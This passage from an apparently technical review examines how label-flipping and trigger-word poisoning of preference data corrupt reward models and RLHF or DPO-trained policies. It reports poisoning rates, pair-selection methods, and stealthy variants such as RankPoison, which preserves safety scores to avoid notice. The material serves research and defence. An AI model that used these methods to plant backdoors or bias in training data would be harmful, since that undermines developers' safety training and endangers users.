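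Wrong labels can also follow a pattern based on answer length rather than subject. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with length-dependent flips in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO, measuring how often the reward implied by the trained policy agreed with annotators' choices. Agreement was 63.3% with clean labels and 62.3% with 10% random flips, but only 51.7% with 10% length-dependent flips, barely better than chance. At higher rates, the results rose and fell between about 52% and 54%, so the exact figures are probably not very reliable, but the drop from 63% is too large to dismiss.

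Wu also concentrated the flipped labels by score gap, flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in one experiment and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the large-gap pairs and 20% when Wu flipped 30% at random.

This result seems backwards, since a wrong label on a clear case is a worse mistake. The vote counts partly explain it, because a 55-to-45 split reverses after 6 flips, while a 95-to-5 split takes 46. But Wu flipped every pair in the chosen group, which should reverse clear cases too, so the vote counts can't be the full explanation. Wu thinks close calls supply more of what a reward model learns from, though the experiment doesn't test this separately.

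Gao and colleagues appear to contradict Wu. Two of their three kinds of noise also fell mostly on close calls, but neither did noticeably more harm than random flips. This is likely because their noise was class-preserving, meaning that the better answer always had more than an even chance of being labeled better, however close the call. Uncertainty about close calls is therefore probably not very dangerous, whereas consistently mislabeling them is.

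### Why a trigger needs less

To change how a reward model scores answers on a subject, an attacker has to outweigh the honest labels on that subject. With a trigger, there are far fewer honest labels to outweigh. If the trigger is a word that nobody else uses, every record containing it comes from the attacker and favours the unsafe answer. In the vote-counting example, a single such record would decide the result. A common word would make a much worse trigger, because it would also appear in honest records that contradict the corrupted ones.

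One record is not enough in practice, because a triggered prompt also contains an ordinary harmful request, and thousands of honest records favour the safe answer to requests like that. The reward model has to learn an exception. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and write the safe answer's lead over the unsafe one as

lead = a + b·t

Honest records all have t = 0, so they fix a, perhaps at 1.10, and put no constraint on b. The corrupted records push b down, and once b is below −1.10, the reward model scores the unsafe answer higher whenever the trigger appears. Since a need not change, the reward model can behave as before on every prompt without the trigger.

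The exception is harder to learn than it looks because the trigger word is in the prompt, which both answers share. Adding points whenever the word appears would raise both answers equally and leave the difference between their scores unchanged. The reward model has to learn that the word changes which kind of answer is better.

Work on ordinary classifiers supports the idea that this takes spare capacity. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that a classifier must become considerably more complex to learn a trigger, and that strong regularisation (a penalty on complexity) can prevent this while preserving accuracy on clean data. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a learning problem's "memorization capacity" as, roughly, the room it leaves for fitting marked, mislabelled examples without hurting performance on normal ones. They prove that some problems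 leave too little room for a backdoor to succeed, though large neural networks usually have plenty. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis of simpler models, finds that separate quantities govern clean accuracy and attack success, so both can be high.

### Why real reward models don't simply count votes

The examples so far treat each subject separately. A real preference dataset rarely contains the same comparison twice, so a reward model has to generalise from similar ones. It turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them. Records that share features therefore affect each other's scores.

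Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish between two subjects, each with 100 comparisons split 75 to 25 in favour of the safe answer. It is then trained on a combined split of 150 to 50. If an attacker flips 26 of the safe labels on the first subject, enough to reverse that subject on its own, the combined split becomes 124 to 76. The safe answer still wins on both subjects, so the attack fails, but the preference for it drops from 75% to 62% even on the subject the attacker never touched. Flipping 51 labels would reverse both subjects at once. Real reward models separate subjects partially, to the extent that their features differ.

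In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) mainly analyze a reward model that computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features. For each pair of answers, the label sets the sign of the difference between their features. The trained reward depends on the labels only through the sum of these signed differences over the whole dataset. Two different sets of flips that change this sum equally will therefore produce the same reward model. One set may be much smaller than the other, so an attacker may be able to get the same result with far fewer flips. The more records there are relative to features, the more such substitutes exist.

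They tested this on an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make models write longer answers. On Anthropic's 160,800 pairs, they could cut the number of flips by 20–30%. The reduction was 8–13% on a safety dataset of 73,907 pairs, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had fewer pairs than features. But all three models they trained on the Anthropic data with fewer flips lengthened their answers less than under the original attack, one of them by only half as much. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the reward model's features and that the features stay fixed, whereas developers normally train the whole network.

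### How few flips it takes

Junlin Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest experiments on concentrated flips in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker can only flip labels, and tries either to promote a chosen outcome, so that the reward model scores it above the alternatives, or to demote it. They made the task as hard as possible by promoting the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

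Gradient-based attacks estimate how each label flip would change the trained reward model, which takes a lot of computation. Simpler attacks rank records by their similarity to the target. Neither type was best in every case, as the results for promotion show.

| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% | Only similarity ranking was practical |
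| Simulated robots, three tasks | 10% | About 90% on one task, just over 50% on two | Gradient-based, but about equal at 1–5% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% at best | About equal |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% | Similarity ranking, by a wide margin |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% | Gradient-based, slightly |

For demotion, similarity ranking usually worked best on the Atari games as well, and on one robot task it succeeded nearly every time with 1% of labels flipped. An attacker evidently doesn't need much expertise. Overall accuracy on test data fell only slightly in most of these experiments.

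The language model result is the most alarming, since 0.3% of roughly 30,000 pairs is only about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the dataset, which has a limited range of prompts and many identical or very similar answers. A target answer therefore has many near-copies, and flipping their labels is much like flipping several labels on the target itself. More varied data would presumably be harder to attack this way.

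The 100% figure also describes only how one target answer ranked against others, not whether the reward model had come to favour harmful answers in general. It comes from a single training run because repeating it would have been too expensive, whereas the other experiments used five. Wu and colleagues found that the effect could reach a policy. After RLHF with 1% of the labels flipped, the policy chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

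In their Amazon experiments, the linear model and the neural network were almost equally accurate on clean test data, at 91.5% and 92.3%. But the neural network fitted all of its training labels, while the linear model fitted only 92.3% of them, and the attack needed twice as many flipped labels to succeed every time against the linear model. A model with enough spare capacity to fit every label can also fit the wrong ones. Kusaka and colleagues found, by contrast, that reward models with more features are harder to attack, but their result is for fixed features. They also show that an attack can become much easier in the worst case when the model can adjust its features during training.

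It's less clear that a real annotator could do any of this. Only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the full safety dataset, so an equal share would be 1.4% of the labels, nearly five times what the language model attack needed. But Wu and colleagues let their attacker choose from the entire dataset, whereas an annotator with an equal share would see only about one in 70 of the records resembling the target. In the robot and Atari experiments, success declined fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the data, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat that test on the language model.

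## When does the language model inherit a corrupted reward model?

A corrupted reward model does harm only if it changes the policy trained against its scores, because users see only the policy's answers. In theory, small errors in the scores could change the policy enormously. In experiments the effects are usually smaller, mainly because a policy learns from the answers it writes during training, and it may hardly ever write the ones that a corrupted reward model overrates.

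### What the objective allows

Written out in full, the best policy under the RLHF objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms of this formula and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π and a given prompt,

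E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that disappears only when π equals π*.

When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and leaves a simple sum:

log(π*(a|x)/π*(b|x)) = log(π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)) + (r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β

The left side is the log-odds of a over b. Suppose a is a safe answer and b an unsafe one. A clean reward model scores a one point higher than b, and a corrupted one scores it one point lower. At β = 0.1, the last term falls from +10 to −10, which lowers the log-odds by 20 and divides the odds by about 485 million. If the reference policy found the two answers equally likely, the best policy under the clean scores would give the unsafe answer about once in 22,000 attempts. The best policy under the corrupted scores would give the safe answer about as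 rarely. At β = 1, the same reversal only lowers the safe answer's share from 73% to 27%.

The optimal policy can give an answer most of the time even if the reference policy almost never does. Suppose the reference policy gives an unsafe answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it two points above every other answer. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time.

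Under the same formula, an attacker who wants to raise an answer's probability from 1% to 90% must raise its log-odds by about 6.8, which takes a score advantage of 6.8β over the alternatives. That is 0.68 points at β = 0.1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula an answer with that advantage wins only 66% of comparisons. At β = 1 the attacker needs 6.8 points, which corresponds to labels that favour the answer 99.9% of the time. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse how many new preference pairs an attacker must add to force a chosen policy on a simplified learner. With a KL penalty, their bounds depend on β and on how far the chosen policy lies from the reference. They assume the attacker knows the whole setup and can write pairs of answers that differ in whatever way the attack requires.

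### Why training rarely gets that far

These calculations describe where training would end if it could search every possible answer, but PPO and best-of-N work from samples. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never come up in a run the size of InstructGPT's, which used about 31,000 prompts, so the policy couldn't learn from that answer's reward.

In best-of-N sampling, if the policy gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among 32 samples is 1 − (1 − p)³². That chance is 81% when p is 5%, 28% when p is 1%, and 3% when p is 0.1%.

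Repeating the process can make a rare corrupted answer common. Suppose the reward model picks the corrupted answer whenever it appears, and the next model copies those picks exactly. An answer that starts at 1% then reaches 28% after one round and nearly 100% after two. One that starts at 0.1% reaches 3%, then 64%, then nearly 100%.

Real reward models are less consistent, and a corrupted answer has to beat the best of the other 31 samples. If the scores of corrupted and ordinary answers follow bell curves of equal width, a corrupted answer that beats a single ordinary one 83% of the time beats the best of 31 only about 26% of the time. One that wins 95% of single comparisons beats the best of 31 about 60% of the time. So a reward model has to favour corrupted answers quite strongly before best-of-N will pick them reliably.

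PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which nudge the policy towards answers that earn more than its average reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse what these methods do with wrong rewards. In their simplest case there is one prompt, no KL penalty, and no two answers share any features. The logit of an answer y (the raw number from which the policy computes its probability) then changes at the rate

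π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the answers that the policy currently gives. An inflated score therefore does little harm if it is still below r̄. If it is above r̄, the push is proportional to how often the policy already gives the answer.

This makes rare answers spread very slowly. With only two possible answers and a fixed difference in reward, an answer that starts at 1% probability takes a little over four times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. An answer that starts at 0.1% takes about 40 times as long as one that starts at 5%.

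Shang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if two reward functions disagree only about answers the starting policy rarely gives, the policies trained on them stay close together. This would hold even if training computed its updates over every possible answer, so failing to sample rare answers is only part of the reason they matter so little. The guarantee weakens as training goes on, because the starting probability it allows for these answers shrinks exponentially with training time. An error with no visible effect early in training could therefore have one later.

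### A jailbreak backdoor through PPO

Rando and Tramèr tested whether their secret-word backdoor would survive both reward-model training and PPO. They simulated the attack on Anthropic's harmlessness dataset of about 42,500 pairs, using LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found that the reward models were easy to corrupt.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B accuracy with trigger | 7B accuracy without | 13B accuracy with trigger | 13B accuracy without |
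|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 74.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 74.6% | 42.0% | 75.8% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 74.1% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 74.4% | 28.7% | 77.0% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 74.1% | 28.4% | 75.2% |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer reply higher. A reward model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly would fall to 27% if the trigger reversed all its rankings. Poisoning 212 records (0.5%) moved the 7B model's accuracy about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and poisoning 5% moved it nearly all the way. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder, gave similar results overall.

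The policies were much harder to corrupt than the reward models. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO against the 7B reward models, then gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the secret word. They removed the secret word from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the answers, so that the word could not affect the scores. After one pass through the training prompts, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,100 records, and was stronger at 10%. Both model sizes became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate. On average, answers to prompts without the secret word stayed as safe as before.

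A poisoning rate of 3% was enough in two variations. In one, PPO made a second pass over the same prompts, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. That is a little surprising, because the policy encounters the secret word about 2,550 times in two passes at 3% and only about 2,130 times in one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy is trained on. A likely reason is that the reward model was less corrupted at 3%, where it still ranked 38% of the triggered pairs correctly.

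The other variation restricted the poison to prompts about murder. The backdoor then worked well on that topic and poorly on others. Training the policy to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference.

Rando and Tramèr made two assumptions that favour the attacker. The first is that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts for PPO, as Anthropic's researchers had suggested, so the secret word also appears in the PPO prompts. A higher poisoning rate therefore helps the attacker twice, by making the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings and by giving the policy more triggered prompts to train on. If the developer used new prompts, the secret word might never appear during PPO, and the reward model's backdoor would then not affect the policy. The second assumption is that nobody checks the labels, although the poisoned ones are plainly wrong.

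Rando and Tramèr's main experiments also included the poisoned data in the SFT stage, which may have made the policy more willing to comply with triggered requests before PPO began. They say they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works after clean SFT. But Sanderson and colleagues, using different models and a different trigger, found that poisoning only the reward model and PPO data had almost no effect on the finished model, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

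Other features of the experiment may have made the attack look harder than it is. The attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack, because the prompts and replies came from an existing dataset produced partly with other models. A developer who collects new labels throughout training might give an attacker more chances to adapt. Rando and Tramèr also found RLHF delicate to run, and some of their models still wrote poor answers after much tuning.

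They consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker. On a team the size of InstructGPT's, two annotators would have to cooperate and mislabel everything they saw. On a project with thousands of annotators, the attack would take hundreds of them.

PPO did give the attacker one advantage, because it spread the backdoor to new prompts and topics. When Rando and Tramèr trained models on the same poisoned data with SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not spread this way. They think PPO spreads it further because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, including answers on subjects the attacker did not poison.

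### Praise and criticism through best-of-N

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested their trigger-free attack on six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They tried to plant both flattering and hostile mentions of each target, using two datasets, for a total of 24 cases.

They added 3,500 new preference pairs (1% of the total) to a dataset built from Reddit votes and 2,000 (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also added some of the poisoned answers to the SFT data, in amounts equal to 5.1% of the size of the Reddit set and 2.3% of the Anthropic set. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion.

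Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the reward models by pairing each poisoned answer with the answer that people had originally preferred. On the Anthropic data, a clean reward model scored the poisoned answer higher in 22% of pairs, and the poisoned reward models did so in 88% on average. On the Reddit data, the figure rose from 65% to 90%. The 65% is surprisingly high for a reward model that nobody had trained to favour any company or group. A language model had written the poisoned answers, and the reward model may have scored them higher for their style. Poisoning barely changed accuracy on ordinary pairs in either dataset.

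The policy then went through three rounds of best-of-N with 32 samples per prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers by the end. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. The first round at least doubled the share of wanted mentions in 16 cases. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 cases that aimed for praise, more than 90% of the final answers contained it, even when it was irrelevant to the question. No attack that aimed for criticism got above about 75%.

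Some of the individual cases show how much the outcome varied.

| Target and tone | Dataset | Reward model favours poisoned answer | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, praise | Anthropic | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Coca-Cola, praise | Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, criticism | Anthropic | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
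| Shell, criticism | Reddit | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Coca-Cola, criticism | Anthropic | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Pfizer, criticism | Anthropic | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even the fastest growth was slower than the ideal calculation predicts. If selection and copying were perfect, a mention that starts at 3.1% would reach about 64% after one round, but praise for refugees reached 20%.

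Baumgärtner and colleagues draw two thresholds from the 24 cases. First, they say the reward model must favour the poisoned answer in at least 82.8% of pairs for an attack to succeed. Three of the four attacks below that level failed, and the exception was criticism of Coca-Cola on the Anthropic data. Second, every attack succeeded when the model after SFT already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers.

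Neither threshold is a reliable rule. Three attacks failed even though the reward model was above 82.8%. All 12 cases that started above 5.3% succeeded, but so did 6 of the 12 that started at or below it. In the first two rows of the table, praise for refugees and praise for Coca-Cola started from almost the same share of answers, and their reward models favoured the poison about equally, yet one nearly took over and the other hardly grew.

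One possible explanation is that the reward model was tested on answers from a more capable language model, not on the policy's own writing. The more capable model was instructed to work the target into an existing good reply. A reward model might score those answers highly and still give low scores to the policy's clumsier mentions of the target.

The reward model results give some idea of how many records the attack needs. When Baumgärtner and colleagues injected 2,000 pairs into the Reddit data instead of 3,500, the average share of pairs in which the reward model scored the poison higher fell from 90% to 79%. They did not train policies against these weaker reward models, so it's unclear how many of the attacks would still have worked.

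They also tested what would happen if an attacker could poison the SFT data but not the reward model. At each stage, they had a clean reward model choose the best of the poisoned policy's answers. After SFT and after the first round, it chose few answers with the mention the attacker wanted, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model ranked them highly. It chose them often only once most of the available answers contained the mention.

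This suggests that the reward model drives the early growth, and that getting its data from a separate source would make the attack harder. But the clean reward model only re-ranked answers from policies already trained with a poisoned one. Nobody trained a new policy on its choices, so the experiment doesn't show what an attack on SFT alone would have achieved. It also didn't test a poisoned reward model with clean SFT.

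### Longer answers through PPO

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing that case in *RLHFPoison*. They trained LLaMA-7B with SFT on a public set of instructions that they had not poisoned, then corrupted only the preference labels. Their attacker wanted the model to write longer answers, which cost more for anyone who pays by the token (a word or part of a word). The model also had to stay safe so that the attack would go unnoticed.

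Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, flips 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. It selects flips that favour longer answers and avoids those that would most disturb the reward model's safety judgements. For comparison, they also flipped 5% of labels at random among the pairs in which the longer answer was originally rejected.

| | Clean labels | Random flips towards length | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
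| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers about 36% longer. Surprisingly, the poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher only half the time (third row). The clean reward model had tended to score shorter answers higher, and the attack seems to have removed that tendency without adding a clear bias towards length. Even this change was enough to alter the policy noticeably.

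Wang and colleagues say that RankPoison maintained good safety. The reward-model results support this, since the poisoned model's safety accuracy fell by only one point and a clean reward model gave the poisoned policy's answers a slightly higher average score than the clean policy's. But a separate classifier judged 9.9% of the poisoned policy's answers harmful, up about a third from 7.4%. The attack preserved safety better in other experiments. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the harmful share rose only from 4.7% to 5.4%, and on Anthropic's harmlessness data it fell very slightly while answers grew from 42 to 55 tokens.

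Selecting the labels carefully mattered. When Wang and colleagues left out the step that protects safety, the average answer grew to 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. That step used a clean reward model, though a public harmfulness classifier worked about as well.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, neither RankPoison nor random flipping made answers longer. RankPoison needed about 3%, similar to the range in which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor began to work. Unlike the backdoor's attacker, RankPoison's attacker could only flip labels and did not need to add anything to the prompts. However, this attacker could search the entire dataset for suitable pairs, which an ordinary annotator could not do.

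Wang and colleagues also tried to restrict the effect to questions that start with a common question word. Answers to those questions were longer than the clean model's in 70% of cases, compared with 54% for other questions, so some of the effect spread to the other questions. The share of harmful answers to the other questions also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%.

Length suits this kind of attack because the policy's answers to any prompt already vary in length, so PPO always has some longer ones to reinforce. The same is true of punctuation. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels towards answers with more exclamation marks, and the share of the policy's answers that contained one rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Fully complying with a request that the model has learned to refuse is a much bigger change, and the policy may almost never produce such an answer on its own.

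### Why the reward model is easier to corrupt than the policy

A test of a reward model supplies the bad answer for it to score. Each of Rando and Tramèr's test pairs contained a harmful reply that an annotator had already obtained from some model, and the reward model only had to score it above the safer one. But the policy has to generate the harmful reply itself before the corrupted score can reinforce it.

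Changing the policy's usual answer also takes a larger score gap than making the reward model wrong. A reward model is wrong about a pair if it scores the unsafe answer even slightly higher. But if the reference policy favours refusal by 99 to 1, the formula for the best policy makes the unsafe answer the likelier one only when its score is higher by more than β · ln 99, which is 0.46 points at β = 0.1 and 4.6 points at β = 1. A weakly corrupted reward model can therefore fail most of its tests with the trigger without changing the policy's usual answer, even if training reaches the best policy.

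*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to what a policy will learn. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but the speed of training depends on how widely scores vary among the answers the policy is likely to give. If a policy complies with a request with probability p and refuses otherwise, and the two answers' scores differ by g points, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p)g². With a gap of two points, the variance is 1 when the policy complies half the time and about 0.04 when it complies 1% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise the reward grows as the variance, averaged over the training prompts, shrinks. They also construct a case in which a policy learns more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an almost completely inaccurate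 one. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the link between variance and speed.

Their work is about uncorrupted reward models, but the reasoning should apply to corrupted ones too. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied how long they trained the poisoned reward model. Of the three versions they compared, the one trained for a single pass over the data most often scored longer answers higher, yet the policy trained against it wrote the shortest answers. Yang and colleagues describe the effect of preference data on the learned policy as "less direct and harder to predict" than that of the numerical rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.

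This uncertainty is a problem for attackers, who may not be able to test the policy they are trying to corrupt, and for developers who reuse a reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that one policy can learn a lot from a reward model while another learns almost nothing from the same one. A corrupted reward model may therefore appear harmless when a developer tries it on a policy that nearly always refuses, but still damage a later policy that complies more often.

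## Is training directly on preferences, without a reward model, easier to poison?

A corrupted reward model may do little harm, because the policy may never produce the answers that the reward model overrates. DPO lacks this protection because it trains the policy directly on the labeled preference pairs. Each pair supplies both answers, so training can reinforce the bad one without the policy first producing it by chance.

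In theory, skipping the reward model shouldn't make poisoning easier. Kusaka and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy when they use the same labels, so the same corruption should lead both to the same result. Any difference must come from real training falling short of that optimum.

### What a flipped pair does to a DPO update

For a given pair, let m be the policy's margin in favour of the answer marked as better:

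m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(m). One training step moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

β · σ(−m) · v, where v = ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)

The vector v is the direction in which the winner gains probability relative to the loser, and σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight then shrinks for pairs that the policy ranks the same way as the label and grows for pairs that it ranks the opposite way. Flipping a pair's label reverses the direction of its update and changes its weight to σ(m).

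| Margin for the honest winner | Weight with the honest label | Weight after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a margin of 3, a flipped label pushes about 20 times as hard as an honest label on the same pair. The two sides therefore balance when about 20 honest labels face one flipped label, which is the 95-to-5 split that a margin of 3 represents under the Bradley-Terry formula. This weighting doesn't let a minority of labels outweigh the majority, and it applies to reward models as well as DPO because both train on the same logistic loss.

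The two weights in each row add up to 1. A flip replaces a push of βσ(−m)v with one of −βσ(m)v, so the update changes by exactly −βv, whatever the margin is. Yang and colleagues built their May 2026 analysis on this fact. They study log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ(x,y)), where ψ is a fixed list of features and θ holds the trained parameters. For these policies, v is the difference between the two answers' features, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. In a real language model, v changes as the parameters change, so the shift does too.

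For log-linear policies, an attacker could therefore calculate the effect of each flip before training begins, and the effects of separate flips add together. Yang and colleagues show that it is still computationally hard, in general, to tell whether any set of flips reaches a chosen policy. They also show that the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's chosen policy. The more strongly the clean data push training away from that policy, the more labels the attacker must corrupt. A defender can also calculate the size of each shift, and Yang and colleagues later used this to design more robust variants of DPO.

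### Half a percent against five percent

The best-known evidence that DPO is fragile comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* They planted the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr in the same Anthropic harmlessness data, but trained with DPO. In some runs they chose the pairs to poison at random, and in others they used a model trained on the clean data to find the pairs that would have the most influence.

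GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the finished models' answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5, and a clean reward model measured how much worse the answers became when the trigger was present. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Pairs corrupted | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, selected pairs |
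|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Corrupting a selected 0.5% of the pairs (about 212 records) was as effective as corrupting 4% or 5% at random by GPT-4's ratings, but somewhat less effective by the reward model's measure. The attack also needed repeated training. After two passes, the selected 0.5% received a rating of only 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs at the same rate.

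Pathmanathan and colleagues compare the 0.5% that DPO needed with the roughly 4% that PPO needed in Rando and Tramèr's work, but the first figure is for selected pairs and the second is for random ones. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose pairs at random, DPO also needed 4% to 5%, and they say it was then no more vulnerable than PPO. On this evidence, most of the difference comes from how the pairs were chosen.

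Choosing which examples to poison may work better under DPO. Rando and Tramèr gained little by concentrating on the most harmful conversations, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make this sort of targeting less effective. But careful selection did help Wang and colleagues lengthen a policy's answers through PPO. Nobody seems to have tried equally good selection methods on both DPO and PPO.

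Selection also requires access to the whole dataset and a clean model trained on it, preferably the same model that the developer will use. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential 0.5% of pairs for three models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of them, and Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. An ordinary annotator wouldn't have this access, but someone who tampers with a public dataset that developers use to train a public model might.

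Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. On Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the pairs, even when they chose which pairs to flip, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Flipping half of the labels at random leaves no information in them, so it amounts to cancelling the safety training. Smaller amounts of flipping degrade DPO gradually. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against one trained on clean labels fell from 50% with no flips to 34.5% at the highest share of flips tested.

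Sanderson and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly, using the same data and the same trigger for both. They chose the poisoned pairs at random and tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model after clean SFT. Poisoning 2% of the pairs gave DPO a 100% attack success rate, while poisoning 5% of the pairs used for the reward model and PPO had almost no effect. This suggests that DPO is easier to backdoor, even when the poisoned pairs aren't specially selected. Pathmanathan and colleagues may have seen no such gap because the PPO figure they relied on came from runs in which the SFT data were also poisoned. But Sanderson and colleagues tested only one small model, and because the PPO attack failed, their experiment can't show how large the difference is.

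### Two attacks on 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested many more models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 22 of the models with DPO after clean SFT and tried two attacks, both triggered by a short, ordinary sentence at the end of the prompt.

The first attack, content injection, is meant to make the model mention a particular name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). Fu and colleagues had a language model work the name or topic into the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's data. They measured success by how much more often the poisoned model mentioned it than a clean model did when the trigger was present. The second attack, alignment deterioration, is meant to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. They flipped the preference in 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate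 scores for each quality, and measured the drop with an independent reward model.

Average success at content injection ranged from under 1% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results also varied widely within a single model. Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump in 96% more of its triggered answers than the clean model did, but Tesla in only 4% more. Some of this variation comes from the trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the same Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, success ranged from 5% to 97%. A low score in the main comparison therefore doesn't prove that a model resists poisoning.

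Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed. That is true of content injection, but in the second attack the largest model in each family lost more quality than the smallest.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Content injection success | Average loss of quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B, 32B | 8%, 54% | 16, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B, 14B | 37%, 82% | 24, 29 |
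| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 10%, 15% | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | 11%, 9% | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2%, 1% | 24, 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B | 67%, 12% | 20, 24 |

Larger models may have had more to lose, since the score is the drop from each model's own clean performance. Either way, larger size did not protect them. Of the four qualities, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 48, but truthfulness never fell by more than about 20 points or honesty by more than 12.

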